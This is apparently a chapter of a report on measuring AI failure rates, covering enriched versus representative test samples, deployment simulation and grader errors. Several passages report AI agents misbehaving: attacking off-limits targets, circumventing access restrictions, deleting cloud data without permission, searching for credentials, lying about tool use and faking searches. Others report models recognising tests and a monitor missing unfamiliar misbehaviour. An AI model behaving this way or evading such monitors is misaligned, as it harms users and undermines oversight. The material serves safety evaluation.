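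Astra also had an advantage because it trained against some of these attackers. To check whether it had merely learned to recognise their work, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker held out of training. This is a good test of whether Astra's training generalises, but the comparison with earlier models is still unfair because, by the card's description, all the attackers targeted past models. A separate test in the card is fairer because its attackers read each reply and change their strategy over several turns, so each model faces attacks adapted to its behaviour. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement than its score on the fixed set. However, these attackers came out of OpenAI's internal red teaming and might still favour strategies that worked on older models.

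An evaluator can make the comparison fairer by choosing prompts that other models failed. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* does something similar when it groups questions by difficulty, measuring a question's difficulty for each model by the share of the other three models that answer it correctly. An evaluator comparing A with B should leave both out when selecting prompts. The experiments by Phang and colleagues suggest also leaving out any model that shares a base model with only one of the two.

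Another solution is to run both models once on the same random pool of prompts and keep every prompt on which at least one failed. The ratio of A's failures to B's failures is the same among these prompts as in the whole pool, because neither model failed on the discarded prompts. Taking equal numbers of A's failures and B's failures and running both models again can hide a real difference. If 2% of prompts were hard for A and 1% for B, A would fail 1.8 times as often overall, but A would fail on about 23% of such a set and B on about 21%.

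### Effects that vary by regime

An association estimated correctly in the enriched regime may not hold elsewhere. Suppose users dispute an answer in 20% of the million invented conversations, and disputes matter only when the subject is medical.

| | Conversations | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, with a dispute | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Medical, no dispute | 40,000 | 80 | 0.2% |
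| Other, with a dispute | 190,000 | 64 | 0.034% |
| Other, no dispute | 760,000 | 256 | 0.034% |

The risk ratio for disputes is 5 in medical conversations, 1 in the others and about 2 overall. An evaluator who tests only medical conversations will correctly find 5. If disputes cause the extra failures, teaching the model to handle them as well as conversations without disputes would prevent 80 of the 500 failures. An evaluator who assumed a risk ratio of 5 everywhere would expect to prevent about 220.

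Didelez and colleagues point out that the average causal effect of a condition depends on the mix of people in the population, so it may not carry over to another population. Effects in different groups can even cancel out, leaving no average effect. An effect within a group of similar people does not depend on the mix, provided the researchers have accounted for the relevant differences. An evaluator should therefore report the association separately for each regime and include at least one ordinary regime for comparison. This takes planning in an outcome-based sample, because 500 random non-failures from the invented population would include only about five medical conversations with a dispute. The evaluator could draw extra non-failures from medical conversations, as long as the analysis adjusts for subject.

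Selection can also distort differences between models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes two models that perform alike on easy questions and very differently on hard ones, so the difference between their benchmark scores grows with the share of hard questions. The paper proposes two checks. One measures how far the benchmark's distribution of difficulty is from the one the evaluator cares about. The other finds the widest gap between neighbouring difficulty levels, since a model could improve a great deal within that gap without any change in its score.

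If only the mix of prompts differs between the evaluation and the setting of interest, and the model responds to a given prompt the same way in both, an evaluator can correct for the difference by reweighting. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, explains that reweighting fails when the model's behaviour changes, for example after a model update or a change to the prompt template. Reweighting would also fail if a model recognised a test and acted differently. In these cases, the evaluator needs new data from the setting of interest or an explicit model of the change.

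### Pooling groups without bias

In Pearce's example, combining men and women changed the odds ratio slightly, although there was no confounding. The change can be much larger, even if the odds ratio is the same in every group. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on equal numbers of two kinds of task, and adds a deadline to a randomly chosen half of the tasks of each kind.

| | Failure rate with deadline | Failure rate without | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
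|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 6.0 |
| Easy tasks | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 6.0 |
| Both together | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 3.4 |

The deadline multiplies the odds of failure by 6 within each kind of task, but by only 3.4 when the evaluator pools all the kinds. Both figures are correct. They differ because pooling averages the risks, and when failures are common, odds are not proportional to risks, so converting the average risk to odds does not give the average of the odds.

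According to Didelez and colleagues, it is safe to ignore a grouping if it is unrelated to failure once the deadline is known, or unrelated to the deadline once the outcome is known. Task difficulty meets neither condition here. It affects failure, and although the deadlines were random, it is related to the deadline among failures. Hard tasks make up 60 of every 70 failures without a deadline but only 90 of every 130 with one.

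This matters mainly for tests in risky regimes, where a model may fail on half the tasks. Reporting risk differences avoids the difficulty. An evaluator who prefers odds ratios should list the variables held fixed, because two studies that adjusted for different variables can correctly report different odds ratios for the same model.

### Attack success rates on different prompt sets

Red-teaming studies often compare attack success rates from different prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for such a comparison. The underlying quantities must be meaningfully comparable, and each reported rate must validly measure its own quantity. Using the same grader throughout does not ensure the second, because the grader's errors may differ between models.

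Comparisons between risk areas often fail the first requirement. A study may conclude that a model is more vulnerable on crime than on adult content because it complies more often with the crime prompts, even though nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the two sets. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginners' test in one subject and a graduate test in another. In the jailbreak study that included the question about dating apps, political activities had the highest success rate, over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be plainly acceptable in two.

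They do accept the comparison if each set of prompts follows the distribution of harmful requests that real users send in that area. The rates then measure how often the model complies with each kind of request in use, and they can rank the areas differently than a curated set does. In OpenAI's benchmark, GPT-5.4 failed more often on violence than on sexual content. The order was reversed in production, though the production rates were shares of all traffic, not of the requests in each area.

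The number of attempts also needs to match, which it did not in the earlier comparison of 392 replies per prompt with one. The study with the political prompts tested 17 jailbreak methods and counted a prompt as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but its baseline tried each unmodified prompt only once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, that baseline was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified prompt 50 times, with a setting that makes replies more random, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the first study had scored 88%, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The graders differed, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from having more attempts.

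Comparisons between languages have the same problem. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* uses English questions from one benchmark and questions in Indian languages from another. The two sets may differ in subject, difficulty and translation quality, so the paper does not attribute the gap in results to language alone. Isolating the effect of language would require matched translations of the same questions.

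## Models measured on both enriched and representative samples

A developer that tests the same model on both kinds of sample can directly measure the difference between the two failure rates. Williams and colleagues had results from both kinds of sample for four of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models, along with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the most recent of the four, the nonzero failure rates on enriched samples were about 60 to 1,200 times the rates in production.

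### Replaying real conversations

The study's main purpose was to test Deployment Simulation, a way of forecasting a new model's failure rates before release. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Grade the replies. The share that fail is the forecast.
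5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The sample is representative of conversations with the old model. The forecast can still be wrong if users make different requests of the new model, or if the test setup differs from the product. The forecast also covers only one reply per conversation, though simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

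The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern deception, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. To measure how often each behaviour occurred in production, the researchers used about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's second and third weeks of use and about 200,000 from each earlier model.

The enriched sample consisted of the challenging prompts from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, on which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the categories of disallowed content.

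### The measured enrichment factors

The table compares GPT-5.4's failure rates on the two samples. The "violence" category covers graphic depictions of injury, while help with violent acts is counted under "violent wrongdoing".

| Kind of failure | Challenging prompts | Production, per 100,000 turns | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
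| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The factors vary so much that dividing every enriched rate by the harassment factor would overestimate violence at almost four times its real rate and underestimate sexual content at less than a fifth of its real rate.

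The order of the categories also changes. Violence is second on the challenging prompts and fifth in production, while sexual content moves from third to first. The two orders are still related, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. For the three earlier models the correlation is only 0.4 to 0.6, which could easily be due to chance with nine categories.

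One reason for the differences is that the production rate counts every turn, including the great majority unrelated to the category. It therefore depends on how often users raise a subject, which the challenging prompts do not measure.

Sampling error matters too, but it is too small to explain the range. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the scores for the violence category all match multiples of 1/65 to three decimal places, which suggests that the set has 65 prompts. If so, GPT-5.4 failed on 11 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 10% to 28%. Even a 10% failure rate would give an enrichment factor of about 700, more than ten times the factor for sexual content.

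A factor measured on one model may not apply to the next. For hate, the factor was about 1,030 for GPT-5, 420 for GPT-5.1, 120 for GPT-5.2 and 150 for GPT-5.4. Dividing GPT-5.2's enriched rate by GPT-5's factor would have given an estimate of 2 hateful replies per 100,000, but the actual number was 17.8. The factor for violence varied less, from about 800 to 1,280.

### Whether enriched scores show if a model has improved

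Developers often use enriched scores only to compare models. For that purpose, the scores don't need to match production rates, but they should at least move in the same direction. Williams and colleagues checked this for the nine categories across three model changes, 27 comparisons in all. In 13 of them, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The enriched scores moved in the right direction in 7 of these 13, and the simulation did in 12.

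Three of the six misses were ties. All four models had an enriched failure rate of zero for extremism, while their production rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. Judging from the published scores, the extremism set appears to have only 53 prompts. With no failures in 53 prompts, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 5.7% on the failure rate for such prompts, so the set was too small to detect changes of this size.

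In the other three misses, the enriched scores moved in the opposite direction to the production rates. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in production. The same happened on a smaller scale between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the third miss, which the simulation also got wrong, GPT-5.2 had a lower failure rate for sexual content than GPT-5.1 on the challenging prompts (3.9% against 6.6%) but a higher one in production (88.7 against 53.0 per 100,000).

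Limited evidence suggests that simulation predicts direction better than the enriched prompts do. Excluding ties, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the enriched prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 13 comparisons, there were five in which only the simulation was right and none in which only the enriched prompts were. Two equally good methods would produce a split this uneven about 6% of the time, and the comparisons are not fully independent because the same categories and models recur.

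Neither method did well on the 14 smaller changes: the enriched scores were right 9 times and the simulation 8. Small changes are hard to predict partly because production rates also move for other reasons. The researchers found that a single model's rate often varied more during its deployment than the rate changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model) may have caused some of that variation.

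### Calibrating enriched scores on past production rates

An enriched score might still predict a production rate if a developer knows how the two were related in earlier models. For each category, the researchers fitted the equation

ln(production rate) = α × ln(enriched rate) + β

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then entered GPT-5.4's enriched rate to get a forecast. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, they added half a failure and half a non-failure to each set of results. The table compares these forecasts with the simulation and with the simplest forecast of all, that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. All figures are per 100,000 turns, and the calibrated forecasts and simulated rates come from Williams and colleagues.

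| Kind of failure | Actual GPT-5.4 rate | Calibrated enriched forecast | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 24.9 |
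| Self-harm | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

In seven of the nine categories, the calibrated forecast was within a factor of about 2.1 of the actual rate, much closer than the raw enriched rates. It was also closer than the simulation for harassment, violence and self-harm. It missed by factors of about 16 and 46 in the other two categories, which were the ones where GPT-5.4 had no failures in the enriched sample.

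But much of this accuracy came from the past production rates rather than from the enriched scores. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2's production rates was more accurate than the calibrated forecast in five of the nine categories.

The fitted equations explain why. For hate, α is about 0.16, so doubling the enriched failure rate raises the forecast by only 12%. For sexual content, α is about −0.96, because the earlier models that did worse on the challenging prompts had done better in production. GPT-5.4's enriched failure rate rose, so the equation predicted a lower failure rate in production, but the production rate also rose. Three earlier models are too few to establish a relationship with two unknowns.

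### How accurate the simulation was

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, the categories differ so much in frequency that a forecast of no change could also produce a high correlation.

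The researchers had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast for GPT-5.4, but it did not. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. Although the simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, its average score was slightly worse.

The simulation was more useful when rates changed a lot. It had a smaller error than a no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. For example, it predicted 198.2 cases per 100,000 of the model lying about its tools. The actual figure was 206.8, up from 65.0 for GPT-5.2. However, the 8 out of 11 overstates the simulation's advantage, because a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong in categories chosen for having changed. A developer also does not know beforehand which categories will change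 that much.

The simulation's advantage over the calibrated enriched forecasts is less certain than its p-value of 0.047 suggests. The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then revised them in April 2026 after improving the simulation but before looking at the production results. With the revised forecasts, the p-value was 0.006. The researchers later corrected an error in the enriched forecasts, which made those forecasts stronger. Because they had already seen the production results when they found the error, they do not treat the final result as confirmatory.

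The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the fake web searches that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been closer.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between those results and GPT-5.4's real behaviour had to come from the test setup or from chance. The largest errors came mainly from the setup. Without those errors, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. A representative sample of prompts can therefore still give the wrong rate if the model's tools or settings differ from those in the product.

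The simulation was more useful for discovering calculator hacking than for estimating how often it occurred. In a retrospective test, an automated audit of GPT-5.1's simulated replies revealed the behaviour, so OpenAI could have found it before release.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It still recommends enriched tests and red teaming for rare but severe failures.

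### Paired results for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced representative prompts alongside the challenging ones. From the representative prompts, it estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which is equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. On the challenging prompts, 79.0% complied. The production rate was 63.4 violations per 100,000, far closer to the estimate from the representative prompts.

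The gap was similar for GPT-5.5. It failed on 17.8% of the challenging harassment prompts, and OpenAI forecast that about 0.056% of the model's turns in ordinary use would violate the policy, which implies an enrichment factor of about 320. OpenAI later changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the model's production rates.

The two methods gave conflicting results about some changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found two statistically significant changes in simulated rates of disallowed content, one for sexual content and one for bad replies about mental health.

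| Kind of failure | Enriched rate, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated rate, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.6% to 5.2% | 0.05% to 0.07% |
| Mental health | 18.0% to 0.9% | 0.03% to 0.02% |
| Graphic violence | 20.0% to 29.2% | No significant change |

A developer relying on the enriched scores would have missed the 40% rise in sexual content. For mental health, both methods showed improvement, but the enriched rate fell by a factor of 20 and the simulated rate by only about 40%. The enriched mental-health test uses simulated users who try to draw out bad replies, so a model could improve greatly on it while changing much less in ordinary conversations.

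The disagreement about graphic violence may be due to chance. If the set has 65 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed on 13 and Sol on 19, a difference well within sampling error. Some of the significant changes in the simulation may also be due to chance. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of categories, so it should expect about one false alarm for every ten categories that had not changed. OpenAI published these forecasts at release, so the card could not compare them with Sol's production rates.

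### Coding agents

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with Sol as coding agents, on enriched tests and on 54,218 real tasks from its own staff. It replayed each task up to the last turn and let each model finish it. Another model simulated the tools, so neither agent could damage a live system. A judge asked to distinguish Astra's simulated runs from the original ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

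Astra did better than Sol on both kinds of sample, though by different amounts. On the hacking test in which Sol attacked an off-limits target in 55.4% of runs, Astra never did. In another test, where the agent has just met a restriction such as an access-denied message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, a reduction of 70%. On the staff tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%), a reduction of 53%.

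These figures count different behaviours, so dividing one by another would not give an enrichment factor. But they show that Astra's result on the hacking test does not mean it had stopped misbehaving altogether. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

### How recognisable the tests were

Test results may also differ from behaviour in production because models recognise tests. The table shows, by source, how often GPT-5.2 did so in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

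| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentioned oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0.84% |
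| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 16.91% |

The model seemed to rely mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The last column shows how often the model reasoned during the task about how someone might grade or monitor it, which was much less often than the first column might suggest. For example, GPT-5.2 could identify almost every question-answering run as a test when asked, but it reasoned about grading or monitoring in fewer than 1% of those runs.

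The enrichment factors of 60 to 1,200 probably result from the deliberate choice of difficult prompts, which is a much simpler explanation than recognition. The challenging prompts come from real conversations and were not among the tests in this experiment, and OpenAI says that evaluations drawn from production traffic do not have the recognition problem. Recognition would also be expected to make the enriched rates too low, not too high.

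Simulations can be easier to recognise than they were for GPT-5.2. On the staff coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check catches only suspicions that a model writes in its reasoning.

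### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

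The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent production conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So forecasts from a roughly representative sample of old conversations were much closer to production rates than raw scores on prompts chosen for their difficulty, even though those prompts came from OpenAI's own traffic.

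Outside researchers also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception and similar misbehaviour. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for those categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models particularly well, because its users were talking to ChatGPT. The researchers encourage other companies to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour.

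## Why grader errors matter more when failures are rare

OpenAI calculates its production rates from the turns that a grader flagged, but graders miss some failures and flag some acceptable replies. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true failures that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of non-failures that it passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-failures that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are true failures.

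An evaluator can estimate recall and specificity from an enriched test set, because recall is calculated only from the failures and specificity only from the non-failures. Precision, however, changes with the ratio of failures to non-failures.

### The same grader at two base rates

Suppose a grader has 95% recall and 99% specificity. The table shows its results on a test set of 500 failures and 500 non-failures, and on the invented population of a million conversations.

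| | Test set | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 475 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Non-failures flagged | 5 of 500 | 9,995 of 999,500 |
| Share of all conversations flagged | 48% | 1.05% |
| Precision | 99% | 4.5% |

The grader catches 475 failures in both cases, but the population contains about 2,000 times as many non-failures for it to get wrong. In terms of odds,

odds that a flag is correct = (recall / false-positive rate) × odds of failure.

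The first factor is 95 for this grader. In the test set, the odds of failure are 1 to 1, so the odds that a flag is correct are 95 to 1. In the population, the odds of failure are 1 to 1,999, so the odds that a flag is correct fall to about 1 to 21.

The flagged rate is slightly too low in the test set (48% against a true 50%) but 21 times the true rate in the population. Dividing the flagged rate in the test set by the flagged rate in the population gives an enrichment factor of 46, when the true factor is 1,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the base rate below which the flagged rate is too high and above which it is too low. For this grader, that base rate is about 17%.

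Medical researchers face the same limit. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, studied hearing screening for children starting school. Hearing problems were so rare that the researchers had to recruit cases and controls separately, which meant they could not directly estimate the chance that a child who fails the screening has a hearing problem.

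*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 21 graders at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. On 2,482 synthetic edge cases, the graders raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of only 0.6%. The team then reworded the grading instructions, chose a model for each grader, and made many graders run several times and flag a case only if every run failed it. The revised graders raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct (48.9%). The team tuned the graders on these same cases and audited the two sets of flags differently, so the improvement might be smaller on new cases.

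Counting a failure only when several grader runs all flag it helps because this reduces false positives much more than it reduces recall. If the runs' errors were independent, requiring three runs to agree would cut a false-positive rate of 1% to one in a million, while recall would fall only from 95% to 86%. But runs of the same model with the same instructions tend to repeat the same errors, so the real gain is smaller.

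A very low flagged rate limits the number of false positives. When OpenAI's graders flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns for self-harm content, their false-positive rate in that category could hardly have exceeded 3.7 in 100,000. But the flagged rate alone does not show whether most of the flags were correct.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If recall and specificity are known, an evaluator can work back from the flagged rate to the base rate. The flagged rate is

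recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate),

and solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) introduced this correction for medical tests. Applying the correction to the example gives (1.047% − 1%)/(95% − 1%) = 0.05%, the true base rate.

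Lee and colleagues recommend the correction for AI graders partly because it works even if the labelled test set has a different share of failures from the target population, as long as recall and specificity are the same in both. Some newer methods, however, need a representative set of labels. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference, for example, adds the average difference between human and grader labels in the test set to the flagged rate. With the half-and-half set, that would add 2 percentage points to the flagged rate of 1.05% and give an estimated base rate of about 3%, some 60 times too high.

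The Rogan–Gladen correction is unstable when the base rate is well below the false-positive rate. Almost all the flags are then false, and the estimate depends on the small difference between the share of outputs flagged and the false-positive rate. A small error in the assumed specificity can therefore change the estimate by a large factor.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|
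| 98.9% | −0.06% |
| 99.0% | 0.05% |
| 99.1% | 0.16% |

The half-and-half test set cannot distinguish between these values. With 5 false flags among 500 non-failures, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the corrected base rate could be anywhere from below zero to about 0.8%. A negative estimate means that the assumed recall and specificity do not fit the flagged rate, as Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* warns users of its online calculator, so rounding it up to zero would hide the problem.

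An error in recall changes the corrected base rate far less. If the evaluator assumed a recall of 80% instead of 95%, the corrected base rate would be 0.06%. The most efficient set of labels for this grader would have about 900 non-failures for every failure, rather than equal numbers of each, according to the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use.

Even then, people would have to label about 180,000 non-failures to get the standard error of the corrected rate down to half the base rate, however many conversations the grader had rated. They could get the same standard error without a grader by labelling a representative sample of 8,000 conversations. When failures are rare, this grader saves labels only if the base rate is above about 1.2%.

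When a grader flags nothing, the upper limit on the failure rate depends on the share of failures the grader catches. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a test in which a grader that caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns raised no flags. No flags in 1,000 conversations would normally put the limit at 0.3%. If the grader catches one failure in five, the limit is 1.5%, and if nobody knows its recall for the relevant kind of failure, there is no useful limit.

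The study also concludes that the flagged rate from a low-recall grader is always below the true failure rate, but this holds only if there are fewer false positives than missed failures. In the invented population, a grader with 20% recall and 99% specificity would flag 1.01% of conversations, twenty times the true failure rate.

### Obvious failures and easy non-failures

A grader's recall and specificity can differ between a test set and real use. A grader will have higher recall on blatant failures than on subtle ones, and higher specificity on ordinary conversations than on ones that merely resemble failures. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes how a study that recruits patients and controls separately tends to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy".

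*Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) measured the effect across 184 studies. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Studies that recruited patients and controls separately gave ratios about three times as high (confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as studies of an ordinary clinical population.

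The example grader has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1,881. Suppose this is three times the true value. If the error comes from overstated recall, the true recall is 86%, and precision in the population falls only from 4.5% to 4.1%. If it comes from overstated specificity, the true specificity is 97%, and precision falls to 1.6%.

The medical evidence is mildly reassuring about specificity. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found that the effects of bias and variation were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that where a disease was less common, specificity tended to be higher and sensitivity lower. It is unclear whether either pattern holds for AI graders, so an evaluator should still measure specificity on ordinary traffic.

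MagicSchool's test of recall used 570 synthetic failures. The team kept only unambiguous violations. The final graders caught every one, but Rohlfs and colleagues say this is not an estimate of recall in production. Some graders had very few test cases. For a grader that caught 12 out of 12, the lower confidence limit on recall is 73.5%, even for failures this obvious.

OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on both clear and borderline cases. It ran the monitor ten times on each of the 21 transcripts that staff had rated 3. The monitor gave these at least a 3 in 97.6% of runs, compared with 69% for 63 transcripts that staff considered borderline. Some borderline transcripts might not deserve a 3, so some of the lower ratings may have been correct. The 97.6% is less precise than 210 runs might suggest, because the runs covered only 21 transcripts. Even a perfect result on 21 independent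 cases would leave a lower confidence limit of about 84%.

OpenAI also tested how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar misbehaviour by removing each known category from its instructions in turn. The monitor then gave a 3 to fewer than half of the cases it had previously rated 3, though it rated 95% of them at least 2. At the time, staff mainly reviewed transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed many new kinds of severe misbehaviour.

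Recall can also look too high when the grader helped find the known failures. If reviewers check only the flagged conversations in the invented population, they will find 475 failures, all of them flagged, so the grader's recall will appear to be 100%. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors use earlier test results to help decide whom to send for a definitive test. To avoid this, reviewers need to label some unflagged conversations too. They should also label without seeing the grader's verdict, since Lijmer and colleagues found that diagnostic odds ratios were about 1.3 times as high when the people making the final diagnosis knew the test result.

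### Errors that differ between conditions

Grader errors can distort both the failure rate and the association between a condition and failure. Suppose the example grader is equally accurate on very long conversations (condition X) and on the rest.

| | Conversations | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| With X | 100,000 | 190 | 998 |
| Without X | 900,000 | 285 | 8,997 |

If people check every flag and keep only the 475 true failures, the odds ratio is still 6, because the grader missed the same share of failures in both groups. But if the evaluator treats every flag as a failure, the odds ratio is only 1.15. Sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations would not help, because most of the flags would still be false.

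The bias can go the other way if the grader's accuracy depends on the condition. A longer conversation gives the grader more text to misread, so the grader's specificity might be 98% for very long conversations and 99% for the others. Even if length had no effect on failure, the odds ratio calculated from the flags would be about 2. As with unequal selection, the evaluator would mistake a difference in detection for a difference in the model's behaviour.

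The same thing can happen when the groups are two models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on exactly half of a set of prompts and the grader labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. Yet the grader is expected to flag 60% of one system's replies and 46% of the other's, because it catches more of the first system's failures but also wrongly flags more of its safe replies. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real study in which graders often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this error with other models.

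OpenAI found a similar problem in its enriched test for hate. GPT-5.5 appeared to fail on 13.2% of the prompts, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the GPT-5.5 score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Translating such text does not violate its policies. Both models received the same prompts, so GPT-5.5 may have scored worse because it translated the text more often.

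Representative samples can have this problem too. In its simulated ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI saw signs that GPT-5.5 invented facts more often than GPT-5.4. It suspects that removing personal information from conversations causes false positives, perhaps at different rates for the two models.

One remedy is to measure the grader's errors separately for each model. Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do NOT Classify and Count*, with 100 human labels per model and a statistical method that estimates the grader's error rates and the true rate together. Correct images were fairly rare when they asked one image generator for a given number of animals. People judged the number correct in only 5 of 100 images. Across 10,000 images, one automated grader counted no correct images, another 918 and a third 1,006. If only 0.05% of outputs were failures, a random sample of 100 would usually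 include none, so the evaluator would need an enriched set to measure the grader's recall.

Applying a grader's error rates for one model to another model can make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it was 12.7 points behind in one grader's raw scores. After a Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates, it was 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval too wide to be useful.

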